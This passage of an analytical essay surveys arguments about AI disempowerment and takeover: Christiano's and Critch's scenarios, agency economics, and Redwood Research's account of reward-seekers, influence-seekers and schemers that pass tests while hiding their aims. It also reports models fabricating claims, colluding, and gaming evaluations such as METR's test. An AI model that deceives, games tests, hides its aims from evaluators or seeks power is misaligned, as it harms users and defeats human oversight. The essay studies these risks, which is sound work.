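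Having a rival point out lies seems to help much less. When Ying and colleagues let bidders question each other over several rounds, 80 to 92 per cent of sessions still contained deception. The client heard the accusations but could not check who was right.

Punishment may also fail if a model doesn't connect it with its own lies. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowered a merchant's reputation, and so its sales, when it received more complaints than expected from honest mistakes. By itself, the penalty hardly changed what merchants wrote. The researchers then used a short note to instruct merchants whose scores had fallen to reconsider what might have hurt their reputation and sales. When the merchants kept this lesson in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

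Yang and colleagues attribute this to self-interest, because merchants who lost nothing by lying kept lying. But those merchants never received the note. When a version of it appeared in every round, merchants became honest even when they lost nothing by lying, so the note's wording probably explains part of the effect.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour wins, whether or not the model understands why. If El and Zou's customers had been able to spot invented claims and choose the other draft, the same training could have made the models more truthful.

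## Can competition take control from people if no AI system rebels?

Buyers can punish a lie only if they can recognise it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes how people might lose that ability across much of society. In the first part of his essay, nobody builds a machine that plots against its owners. AI systems just become extremely good at pursuing goals that are quick to measure, and people gradually lose their influence over where society is heading. (The second part is about systems that seek influence themselves.)

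### Persuading Bob and informing Bob

Christiano gives the example of a voter, Bob. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find a message that will work. Neither method is much use to someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would contribute to the kind of society he wants. No quick result shows whether Bob was helped well, so the helper has to understand why their help should lead to a good outcome.

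Christiano lists several pairs of this kind:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

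People already find it easier to pursue the goals on the left. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score best.

People will use proxies to direct this power towards what they want, and at first the proxies will work. A company's profit partly reflects how well it serves its customers, as long as selling them useful things is the easiest way to make money. Christiano expects that more powerful optimisation would eventually raise profits mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors might own more and more on paper while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world.

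People can repair the proxies for a while. If a city's police used an AI system to reduce reported crime, and the system did so by discouraging victims from reporting, the city could survey residents instead. If the system then learned to make residents feel safe without protecting them, the city could send inspectors. But policing might become so complex that only another AI system could inspect it. The city would have to train that system on something measurable too, such as whether officials find its reports convincing, so the repair would have the same weakness as the original measure.

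OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was a small version of this problem, but the company's staff could still recognise the fault and withdraw the update. Christiano describes a later stage, when people can no longer understand the evidence well enough to recognise and correct such faults.

Even then, people may not agree that anything is wrong. Many would be getting richer, and experts could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that stopped the process would fall behind economically and militarily.

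In the comments on the essay, Christiano said he thinks people will probably solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also accepted that the first part could mislead readers about timing. The period in which people lose control might last only about a year before AI systems take over by force, but he focused on it because it is the last time anyone could change the outcome.

One commenter expected people to avoid the problem by using AI to improve their own reasoning. This could work well for things like weather forecasts, where people can later check which systems were right. It is less clear how a company would train or sell a system that gives wise advice about laws, because helping people work out what is true is itself one of the hard-to-measure goals.

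### Firms that stop needing people

Christiano's scenario depends on measures that mislead people. The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His main story is about a "production web":

1. Technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers let it do most of their work.
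2. Firms that don't automate their management fall behind, so nearly all of them do it.
3. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mostly with one another. Together they can produce everything they need without people.
4. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. The firms also sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm.
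5. People eventually realise that the firms' goals conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down.
6. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes who does what, but every version ends the same way. In one version, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules loosen them to attract business. A faster version starts with software agents that trade in a digital currency, and by the second year their factories are spreading across the Earth.

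He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue despite interruptions and regardless of which actor performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than stopping one member from going.

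Critch imagines a similar case in war, where two countries deter each other with the threat of total retaliation. If one country's detection system wrongly reports an attack, the result is just as catastrophic whether the system launches the weapons itself or human officers have orders to launch them whenever it reports an attack.

Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down individual AI systems or companies may not be enough. If one firm leaves the production web, another has a competitive reason to replace it. He wants researchers to work on alignment, on reducing competitive pressure, and on better ways for firms and states to cooperate. He connects his stories to Alexander's essay on Moloch but warns against treating these processes as agents.

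The story assumes that firms make the most efficient change whenever they can. A commenter who admired the post found this assumption unconvincing, because large firms can survive for a long time while inefficient and customers may object to automation. Those obstacles could delay the production web, but they could prevent it only if they lasted or if people used the extra time to change the rules.

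### Why would a loyal AI turn against its owners?

The main objection came from Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, in the discussion under Critch's post. Kosoy argued that the systems in Critch's stories are not aligned with the people who own or use them. Christiano asked why a firm whose AI served its shareholders would do any worse, since it could automate just as fully, join the same trading network and produce just as efficiently.

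Competition may explain why such a firm produces a lot, but not why it would spend the proceeds against its owners' interests. If food or oxygen became scarce, an aligned firm should work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. It should also warn its board about what was likely to happen.

Christiano thinks that firms which reinvest everything will outgrow those that spend money on caring for people, but only very slowly. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of income, while another reinvests a smaller share, *s*, and spends the rest on people. Suppose also that both earn the same return and that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested. By the time the average owner is 10,000 times richer, the other is 10,000^(*s*/0.99) times richer.

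| Share of income reinvested | Growth in wealth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900 times | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300 times | 43% |
| 80% | 1,700 times | 17% |
| 50% | 105 times | 1% |

Christiano estimated that an owner who reinvests 95 per cent would lose about half of their share, so this calculation supports his argument even more strongly than his own estimate does. In an economy that has grown so much, a few per cent of income would be far more than people need to live well. He accepts that competition could still do harm through war, or through a race for resources in space if nobody's property is secure.

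In Critch's account, company boards approve a series of small losses of control, more to save time than to save money. An automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system may even warn the board that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to agree on this, and competition law may make an agreement harder.

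Christiano replied that such a system is plainly misaligned. If it needs constant checks to stop it drifting from what its owners want, it has the fault that alignment research is trying to remove.

Their disagreement is partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree, and points out that a number slightly below 1 becomes tiny when multiplied by itself enough times. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what the owners care about, 37 per cent would be left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. But this assumes that the errors build up and nobody corrects them. A system that detected its own mistakes, or asked about the decisions that mattered most, could do much better.

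The rest of the disagreement depends on how much time the checks take. Suppose a company grows only on days when it isn't waiting for its board, and its rivals never wait. If it waits one day in 30, it will keep 74 per cent of its original share by the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold. If it waits every other day, it will keep only 1 per cent. So Critch's story is plausible if the checks are slow and frequent, and Christiano's objection is strong if a system can stay loyal with few checks.

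Critch also argued that groups devoted to production could gain an advantage by cooperating with one another, drawing on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with the same values coordinate more easily. The production-minded parts of rival countries might then work together better than the countries themselves. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose out to one that sold them. Critch said that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. But aligned firms could make the same deal, so his story lacks a clear reason why firms that care only about production would favour one another.

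Carl Shulman, who helped write the 2013 race model, doubted that governments would let the production web grow. He argued that leading powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than their own extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was going to die. Only a handful of governments would have to agree, and they could accept slower growth. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, unless AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

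Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that rival cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century, and only about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power.

Christiano and Shulman are therefore right only if alignment is good enough that AI systems tell their users unwelcome truths and stay loyal when working quickly. If they are right, owners and governments can manage with roughly the coordination they have now. Critch is right only if oversight is slow enough to put careful firms at a serious disadvantage, and if boards and governments keep failing to agree even as the danger grows.

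Christiano later posted a similar scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which alignment is harder and society handles AI more competently than he expects. In the discussion under it, the researcher Rohin Shah observed that Critch presents such events as a failure of coordination and Christiano presents them as a failure of alignment. Shah thought that greatly reducing either failure would make both stories implausible, and Critch agreed. They still disagree about which problem researchers can do most to solve.

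The objection also has a gap. An AI system that maximises a company's share price doesn't necessarily serve the company's shareholders. As another commenter pointed out, shareholders might live near the company's polluting factory or own shares in a competitor that it ruins. Even a system that did serve shareholders might do nothing for people who own no shares.

### What economists know about disloyal agents

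Robin Hanson replied to Christiano's essay with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act for them. An agent who knows or does things the principal can't see may earn more than the job should pay, and economists call the excess an agency rent. The principal may also get less of what they wanted.

Hanson expects such losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. For example, suppose an adviser creates 100 units of value and the principal loses 10 of them. If the adviser created ten times as much, the principal would lose 100 units but keep 900. In Hanson's reading, Christiano fears that the losses will grow so much faster than the gains that people end up far worse off than if they had never used AI. Hanson knows of nothing in the economic literature to support this fear.

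That literature has found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, unpredictable results and easy coordination between agents, but it has not found that cleverer agents are worse, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are usually modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, where it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with stupid ones.

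Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the 2013 race model, discussed the example in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Child monarchs have sometimes lost their thrones to ambitious adults, a danger that models of pay and effort seldom include. Armstrong argued that Hanson's case assumes institutions or rivals can stop agents from abusing their power. A commenter replied that adult rulers lose their thrones too. The example doesn't show that clever advisers are dangerous unless child rulers lost their thrones more often than adults did.

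The economic models also leave out much of what worries Christiano. They usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do and can enforce a contract, and they rarely include an agent much more capable than the principal. Hanson replied that real employers are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to study this if it caused large losses. That is a fair point about human agents, but the gap in ability between people and advanced AI systems might be much larger than the gaps among humans.

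Christiano has since said that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. Ordinary ones could add up until AI systems had more influence over the future than people did. Suppose the law let AI systems own property, and they began with 1 per cent of all capital. If they reinvested all their returns and their capital grew by 10 per cent a year, while people spent half their returns and their capital grew by 5 per cent, the AI systems would own half of all capital after about 99 years. People would by then be about 125 times as rich as at the start.

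In that example, people gain from their agents, as Hanson expects, but still lose much of their control. Hanson had mentioned that AI systems might come to own most capital, but he called this a well-known concern and didn't think it was Christiano's. His reply is therefore a strong argument that delegating work to AI need not make people poorer, but it does much less to show that they couldn't grow rich while losing power.

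The size of the rents still matters, because systems that earn little can't accumulate much. AI systems are easy to copy, so owners could make many of them compete for the same job, which should reduce what each system can keep. Systems would keep more if they did complicated work that people can't monitor, or if they colluded, as leading models have already attempted to do in simulated vending-machine businesses.

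Researchers now apply the economics of agency to AI systems. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines it with agency law. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies it to groups of AI agents in which a supervising model assigns tasks to the others. The supervisor can't see everything the other agents see. This does no harm if they all have the same aims, but it lets an agent with different aims mislead the supervisor. The supervisor is the principal in such a system, and it is also a machine, so a person who trusts its summary is one step further from the work.

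### When institutions no longer depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends these arguments from companies to the economy, culture and the state. These systems have served people partly because they depended on people's work, decisions and participation. If AI could provide all of this better or more cheaply, there would be less pressure on them to respond to human wishes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could lead to an existential catastrophe, even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system is openly hostile.

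Losing influence in one area could weaken people's position in another. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. If automated companies paid most of the tax, the government might listen to their owners first, and citizens would find it harder to win laws protecting their jobs or incomes.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process, in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use and displaces people from jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. Because no single system causes the harm, the proposed remedies are mostly social, such as managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met.

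This poverty would probably be a political failure, because in an economy 10,000 times the size of today's, a 1 per cent tax would raise 100 times today's entire output. Christiano made a similar point to Critch, noting that taxes already move far more from people who save a lot to people who save little than his example would require. People would go hungry in such an economy only if they had lost the power to tax it. The state is therefore probably the most important of the systems that Kulveit and colleagues discuss.

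Aligned AI would help, because citizens with honest AI advisers could see what was happening and vote accordingly. But aligning each system with its user doesn't settle how much power each user should have, and a system loyal to its owner may also help that owner avoid taxes or influence elections.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and a related one by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could lead voters to block automation, and a political crisis or a war could stop companies from building the data centres they need. A convincing scenario has to explain why none of this happens, or why progress resumes afterwards. Christiano's explanation is that a country that stops will fall behind the others, but this wouldn't apply if the leading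 countries stopped together.

Kulveit and colleagues call for more data collection. Ordinary economic figures would be a poor guide, since output and share prices could keep rising while people lost control. More useful measures would be the share of companies' major decisions that a person has reviewed, or the share of each government's revenue that still depends on human work. Without such figures, a gradual loss of control might not prompt anyone to act. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed obvious incidents, but a board that reviewed slightly fewer decisions each year would have no such incident to respond to.

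## Does selection for success produce AI systems that seek influence?

People could lose control to automated firms even if no AI system wanted power. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that developers could also accidentally create systems that do want it, because training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wants influence has a good reason to score well.

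Suppose a developer tries 1,000 versions of a model. Twenty pursue the developer's intended goal, five want influence and behave well to get it, and the other 975 do neither and score badly. If the developer keeps the best 25, influence-seekers go from 0.5 per cent of the versions to 20 per cent, but there is still one for every four versions with the intended goal. The result depends on how often each kind turns up in training, which Christiano says he doesn't know.

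He worries partly because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured that training makes small changes to a model that already does fairly well. A simple model can't plan to gain influence by pretending to be helpful. If it picks up roughly the right goal at that stage, there may be no influence-seeking for later training to strengthen.

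A roughly correct understanding of users may not be enough to prevent influence-seeking, though. Suppose a more capable model still misunderstands its users 5 per cent of the time. One small change would improve its understanding. Another would make it care slightly more about staying in use, which would lead it to study what its graders like. If each change raises the model's score by one point, selecting for a higher score wouldn't favour one over the other. Christiano thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

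### Why influence-seekers would be hard to remove

If a developer gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence, and a careless test for it could make matters worse. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system. These efforts work only while the people or programs checking a system understand more than it does. If only other AI systems could do the checking, they might seek influence too.

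At first, influence-seekers would mostly make themselves useful. They might earn money for their owners or give sensible advice so that people consulted them more often. Occasionally one might fail badly, for example if an automated company disappeared with its customers' money. People would then know there was a problem, but not how large it was. Christiano adds that if people were good at stopping small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

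The worst case in his essay is a chain of failures that people can't recover from, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Influence-seeking systems would stop behaving well once they stood to gain more from the aftermath of a collapse. This could also happen quietly. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignored it.

### Three motives that earn the same reward

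Christiano's argument leaves open what an influence-seeking system would actually be aiming at. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked this out in more detail in 2025 with what it calls the behavioural selection model. The model asks which ways of thinking, or "cognitive patterns", cause themselves to survive training. For an agent that writes software, the chain of causes runs roughly like this:

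1. The agent writes some code.
2. The code passes its tests.
3. The grading program gives a high reward.
4. Training strengthens the pattern of thinking that produced the code.
5. That pattern goes on shaping the agent's behaviour after release.
6. The agent's behaviour has longer-term effects, such as giving it more access or control.

A motive can aim at any point on the chain. An agent might have a collection of narrow habits that happen to produce good scores, such as writing tidy code, flattering the user and typing in the expected answer when a test is faulty. It might want the reward itself, at step 3. Or it might want to be the one doing the work after release, at step 5. All three motives can earn the same reward in training, but they lead to different behaviour elsewhere:

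| Situation | Narrow habits | Wants reward | Wants influence after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training task | Scores well | Scores well | Scores well |
| Faulty test that accepts a typed-in answer | Cheats if that has worked before | Cheats | Cheats unless this might prevent its release |
| Believable offer of control over its own reward | Probably has no habit that fits | Takes it | Turns it down to avoid notice |
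| Unfamiliar work after release | Falls back on old habits | Acts as if someone might still be scoring it | Acts so as to stay in use |

The model also includes what researchers call a schemer, a system with a long-term goal at step 6 that seeks influence only as a means to that goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) gives a reason schemers might be less common than systems that want reward or influence for its own sake. A schemer has to keep recalling why it is cooperating with training. Training never rewards this extra reasoning, so it might fade, leaving a system that cooperates without an ulterior motive.

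The piece acknowledges in a footnote that the same reasoning counts against influence-seekers. In training, the way to gain influence is nearly always to score well, so an influence-seeker's readiness to use other means might fade too. Evaluations before release could preserve that readiness, since a system also has to pass them, but they could preserve a schemer's reasoning as well.

Training can strengthen a broad motive in more situations than a narrow habit. If a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, a habit that suits only one of them gets stronger only there, while a desire for reward can get stronger in all of them. The desire to do what users want is just as broad, and it is at a disadvantage only where faulty grading rewards something else. Developers can try to remove that disadvantage by telling a model during training that it may exploit a faulty test, a technique called inoculation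 prompting. An obedient model can then get the full reward without learning to disobey.

### Influence over what?

In this literature, "influence" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the behavioural selection model, a pattern has influence if it affects what the released model does. Even a harmless habit, such as adding comments to code, has influence in this sense. Christiano mostly means power, such as control over money, machines or institutions. Journalists have added a third meaning, which is skill at influencing people. A reader complained in the comments on Christiano's essay that an article in *Vox* had interpreted him this way.

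Training selects for influence in the first sense almost by definition, since whatever survives training affects the released model. This becomes dangerous only if two more things are true. The surviving pattern must aim at its own survival, which a habit of adding comments does not, and that aim must grow into a desire for power over people.

Redwood Research gives several reasons why a system's tendency to seek influence might grow. Nobody can remove a system that has total power, so a system that wants to stay in use has a reason to seize power if it can do so safely. A system that has secured its release has little more to gain in the short term, so even a slight interest in the distant future could start to affect its choices. A system that thinks about its own goals might also replace a short-sighted one, such as "get selected", with a longer-term one.

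These are plausible guesses, and the piece presents them as such. In its account, an influence-seeker normally cares only about the period over which selection happens, not about the coming decades. Some influence-seekers might be content with harmless work, such as helping review other programmers' code, and developers could offer them this work in return for revealing what they want.

### Why removing the obvious cases can backfire

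*Fitness-Seekers* uses its title for the whole family of systems that want to get selected, or want something close to it. The family includes systems that want a high reward for the whole task and systems that care only about what follows from their current action. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to its return,

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀ is the reward for the current step, *r*₁ the reward for the next, and *γ* a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task. Every action then has the same return (if *γ* is 1), and nobody could tell the two kinds of system apart by their behaviour. The second kind may be safer, because it is nearly impossible to take over anything with one action, although separate actions might still work together.

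Details of the training method can also favour influence-seeking over a desire for reward. Many methods limit how much one result can change the model. For example, a method might count any return above 2 as 2 when strengthening a pattern. A gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a return of 20 would then have an expected return of 2 but an expected effect on selection of only 0.2. A safe choice with a return of 1.5 would have an effect of 1.5. A pattern that sought the highest expected return would take the gamble, while one that sought to be selected would make the safe choice and become more common.

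Developers can probably catch systems that want reward by running what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They give a model real control over its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should do so even if this means nobody will release it, because it cares only about the current reward. An influence-seeker that believes it has this control will refuse, because it wants to be released. The model may not believe the control is real, though.

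So a developer that repeats training until a model passes the test will filter out obvious reward-seekers but not hidden influence-seekers. Suppose 60 per cent of training runs produce an obvious reward-seeker, 5 per cent a hidden influence-seeker and 35 per cent a model that does what its developers intended. The chance that the first model to pass is an influence-seeker is 5 out of 40, or 12.5 per cent. If only 5 per cent of runs produced the intended model and 5 per cent still produced an influence-seeker, the chance would be 50 per cent. Training a model directly to pass the test could be even worse, because a reward-seeker might learn not to believe such offers.

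In this account, competition makes developers more likely to keep selecting models until they no longer see a problem, although it doesn't create the influence-seeker. A developer with plenty of time could keep its best tests out of training and look for the cause each time a model failed one. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that this wouldn't be especially hard. But if training kept producing misaligned models, a developer under competitive pressure could release a model it knew to be misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or lose the race.

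### Selection between systems

Selection continues after release, as customers choose between products and companies copy what sells. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this amounts to natural selection and will tend to favour selfish AI systems. He uses three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- **Variation:** there are many AI systems, with different goals and abilities.
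- **Retention:** new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs.
- **Differential fitness:** some systems spread more than others.

AI systems seem to meet all three. Retention doesn't require anything like reproduction, only some similarity from one version to the next.

Hendrycks expects competition between companies to decide which traits spread. He imagines a company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and a less scrupulous one that tells its agent not to get caught. Like Carlsmith's agent that will lie or steal, the second agent has more options, so it does better on average. Careful companies then fall behind, as in Critch's production web, and copy the winners. Systems that are awkward to switch off also last longer, even if nobody planned it that way.

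Over many generations, a small advantage can make a rare trait common. Suppose 1 per cent of agents break rules when they can get away with it, and this gives them 10 per cent more copies in each generation than the others. They will make up half of all agents after about 48 generations. This would take 24 years if a generation lasted six months, but only two days if agents could revise themselves every hour. Hendrycks imagines hundreds or thousands of revisions an hour.

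Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. He says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument in a shorter form, also counts AI systems as selfish if they help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret. This definition is so broad that even a useful tool with no goals of its own can be selfish. It is therefore much easier to show that selection favours selfishness than to show that it favours systems that want power.

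One of Hendrycks's own examples also shows that a product can lose its users even when it is hard to remove. Microsoft stopped people from uninstalling its browser, Internet Explorer, and some websites required it. People still switched when better browsers came along, because they could see that Internet Explorer was slow and unreliable, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. They would find it much harder to abandon an AI system that ran their finances and hid its faults.

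### Are AI systems more like farm animals?

*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, accepts that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but argues that these conditions are only minimal. Selection in the wild works on small, blind variations that pass from parents to offspring, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from one another, redesign whole systems at once and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich think this makes AI development more like domestication, in which breeders can select for obedience and against aggression. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, Boudry compares AI systems to dogs and argues that even a highly competitive race is unlikely to make them seek power.

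The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that natural selection doesn't depend on biology, can also express this objection. It describes how the average of a trait *z* changes from one generation to the next:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

Here *w* is fitness, the number of copies a system leaves, and *w̄* is its average. The first term on the right is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of changes made while passing the trait on, which designers can influence. Suppose half of all agents break rules and leave 1.1 copies each, while the rest leave one. Selection alone raises the rule-breakers' share from 50 to 52.4 per cent in a generation. If developers also correct one rule-breaker in ten before passing the design on, the share falls to 47.1 per cent, so a modest amount of deliberate correction outweighs a fairly large advantage in selection.

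But developers can correct only what they notice. Dog breeders can see whether a dog bites, and the dog doesn't know what they are looking for. A capable AI system may know what its developers are looking for, and if it behaves well because it expects a test, selection will favour systems that recognise tests. Competition also leaves developers less time to look for faults and gives them less reason to remove a fault that customers like.

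*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from the same comparison. It argues that people select AI systems for being useful, which makes the systems submissive and even sycophantic rather than dominant. It warns that such systems will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update fits this well. But we would expect submissive behaviour both from a tame system and from one that is waiting for a better opportunity.

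Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make superintelligent systems very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses a recent paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that similarly distinguishes breeding, where someone controls reproduction, from ecosystems, where nobody does. Müller and colleagues warn that AI systems able to evolve might be dangerous long before they matched human intelligence. Boudry thinks this is further away than they suggest.

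An escaped AI system would start such evolution only if it found computers to run on and produced varied copies that passed on their differences. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses copy themselves without any variation, so they spread but don't evolve in the usual sense. Having many competing developers would make the first escape more likely, since a single careless company could let it happen.

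### Does it matter how many bad goals there are?

Christiano makes a counting argument when he worries that many goals lead to influence-seeking, while few match what developers intended. Carlsmith used a similar argument in a report on scheming. Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general.

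Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of rules that get all 992 training problems right is 19,999 multiplied by itself almost 100 million times. Practically all of those rules give nonsense on new problems. If training picked one at random, the network would fail, but it learned to add numbers it hadn't seen. Ordinary training doesn't find the bad networks, although they do exist. Other researchers have deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything new.

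Belrose and Pope also doubt that training gives an AI system a goal, right or wrong, that is stored separately from its abilities. They see a goal as a summary of how a system behaves. If a system behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet, they think it has the right goal in every sense that matters. They put the chance that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Counting alone proves very little. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates why with a puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on what "random" means. In a comment, the essay's author gives a biological example. Of all the strings of DNA that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse, very few would produce legs. Yet real animals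 of that intelligence often have legs, because natural selection favoured them.

However, the comparison with addition isn't exact. Researchers can show that a network has learned to add by giving it new problems, which it would fail if it had only memorised answers. An influence-seeking system that understood it was being tested would pass new tests just as a well-meaning one would, so good results on new tasks are strong evidence against memorising but weak evidence against influence-seeking. This argument assumes the system can plan in this way, which a network that adds numbers can't.

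Some of the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay is about simplicity. Training seems to favour simple rules over complicated ones, which explains why the network learned addition. But the simplest goal that fits the training data may not be the intended one. One commenter cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a program trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to go right instead. The developers were able to fix this by moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training levels because they knew what had gone wrong and could easily test for it.

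*Counting arguments in AI safety* disagrees with Belrose and Pope on one point, holding that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train models. That seems about right. Counting is a reason to look for influence-seeking, but it can't show how likely it is.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines two of these attempts. The better known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns an agent that can either shut down or keep going and choose among several further states.

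In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it could stay for good. Three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down gets the highest reward in only two of them, so entering the room is better in the other four. If the room had nine places, shutting down would be best in only one case out of ten. In this sense, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open.

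Thorstad's main complaint is that this falls far short of what people fear. An agent can avoid being shut down without wanting to disempower humanity, and it can want some power without wanting that much. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

He also objects that the theorem treats all assignments of rewards alike, although developers choose the rewards and could give the highest one for accepting a shutdown. He thinks the models describe agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so the claim that a much more capable system would ignore them needs an argument.

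These are good objections to using the theorem as a forecast. They are weaker against Christiano's argument, which assumes that developers choose rewards carefully rather than at random, but can check only behaviour. Moral knowledge doesn't settle the matter either, since an influence-seeker would find it useful to know what people disapprove of. Thorstad grants that understanding morality and being motivated by it are separate questions, but he wants an argument that AI systems will lack the motivation. Christiano offers only the possibility that training won't distinguish systems that have it from systems that don't.

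Thorstad also suggests simple remedies for the other model he examines. For example, designers could make an agent estimate how likely people are to judge an act non-catastrophic, and ignore any act that falls below a threshold. This might work for an agent that considers a few plans. But if an agent searched through a million catastrophic plans and one in 10,000 wrongly passed the threshold, a hundred would get through. If those plans also scored highest on the agent's goal, it would choose among them. This is another case of extremal Goodhart, because the search finds the plans for which the estimate is wrong.

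However, real systems will probably have mixed motives, as Thorstad does, and *Fitness-Seekers* also predicts this. When a system thinks nobody is selecting it, even a little concern for people could improve its behaviour, while a little interest in long-term power could make it worse. It therefore matters which of these motives training happens to leave behind.

### What have current models shown?

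Plenty of evidence shows that training for a score produces models that exploit the score, including the models that learned to exploit gaps in regulations. Redwood Research also reports signs that some current models have motives similar to reward-seeking. In at least one case, researchers saw a model that they had not set up to do so begin to reason about its reward during training. This is better evidence of reward-seeking than cheating is, because a model can cheat out of habit.

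METR, which now assesses OpenAI's models from inside the company, found in June 2026 that cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result on METR's test of how long a task a model can complete. This shows that a frontier model will exploit a test, sometimes enough to affect a measurement people rely on. It doesn't show why the model cheated, since narrow habits, a desire for reward or a desire for release could each produce the same behaviour.

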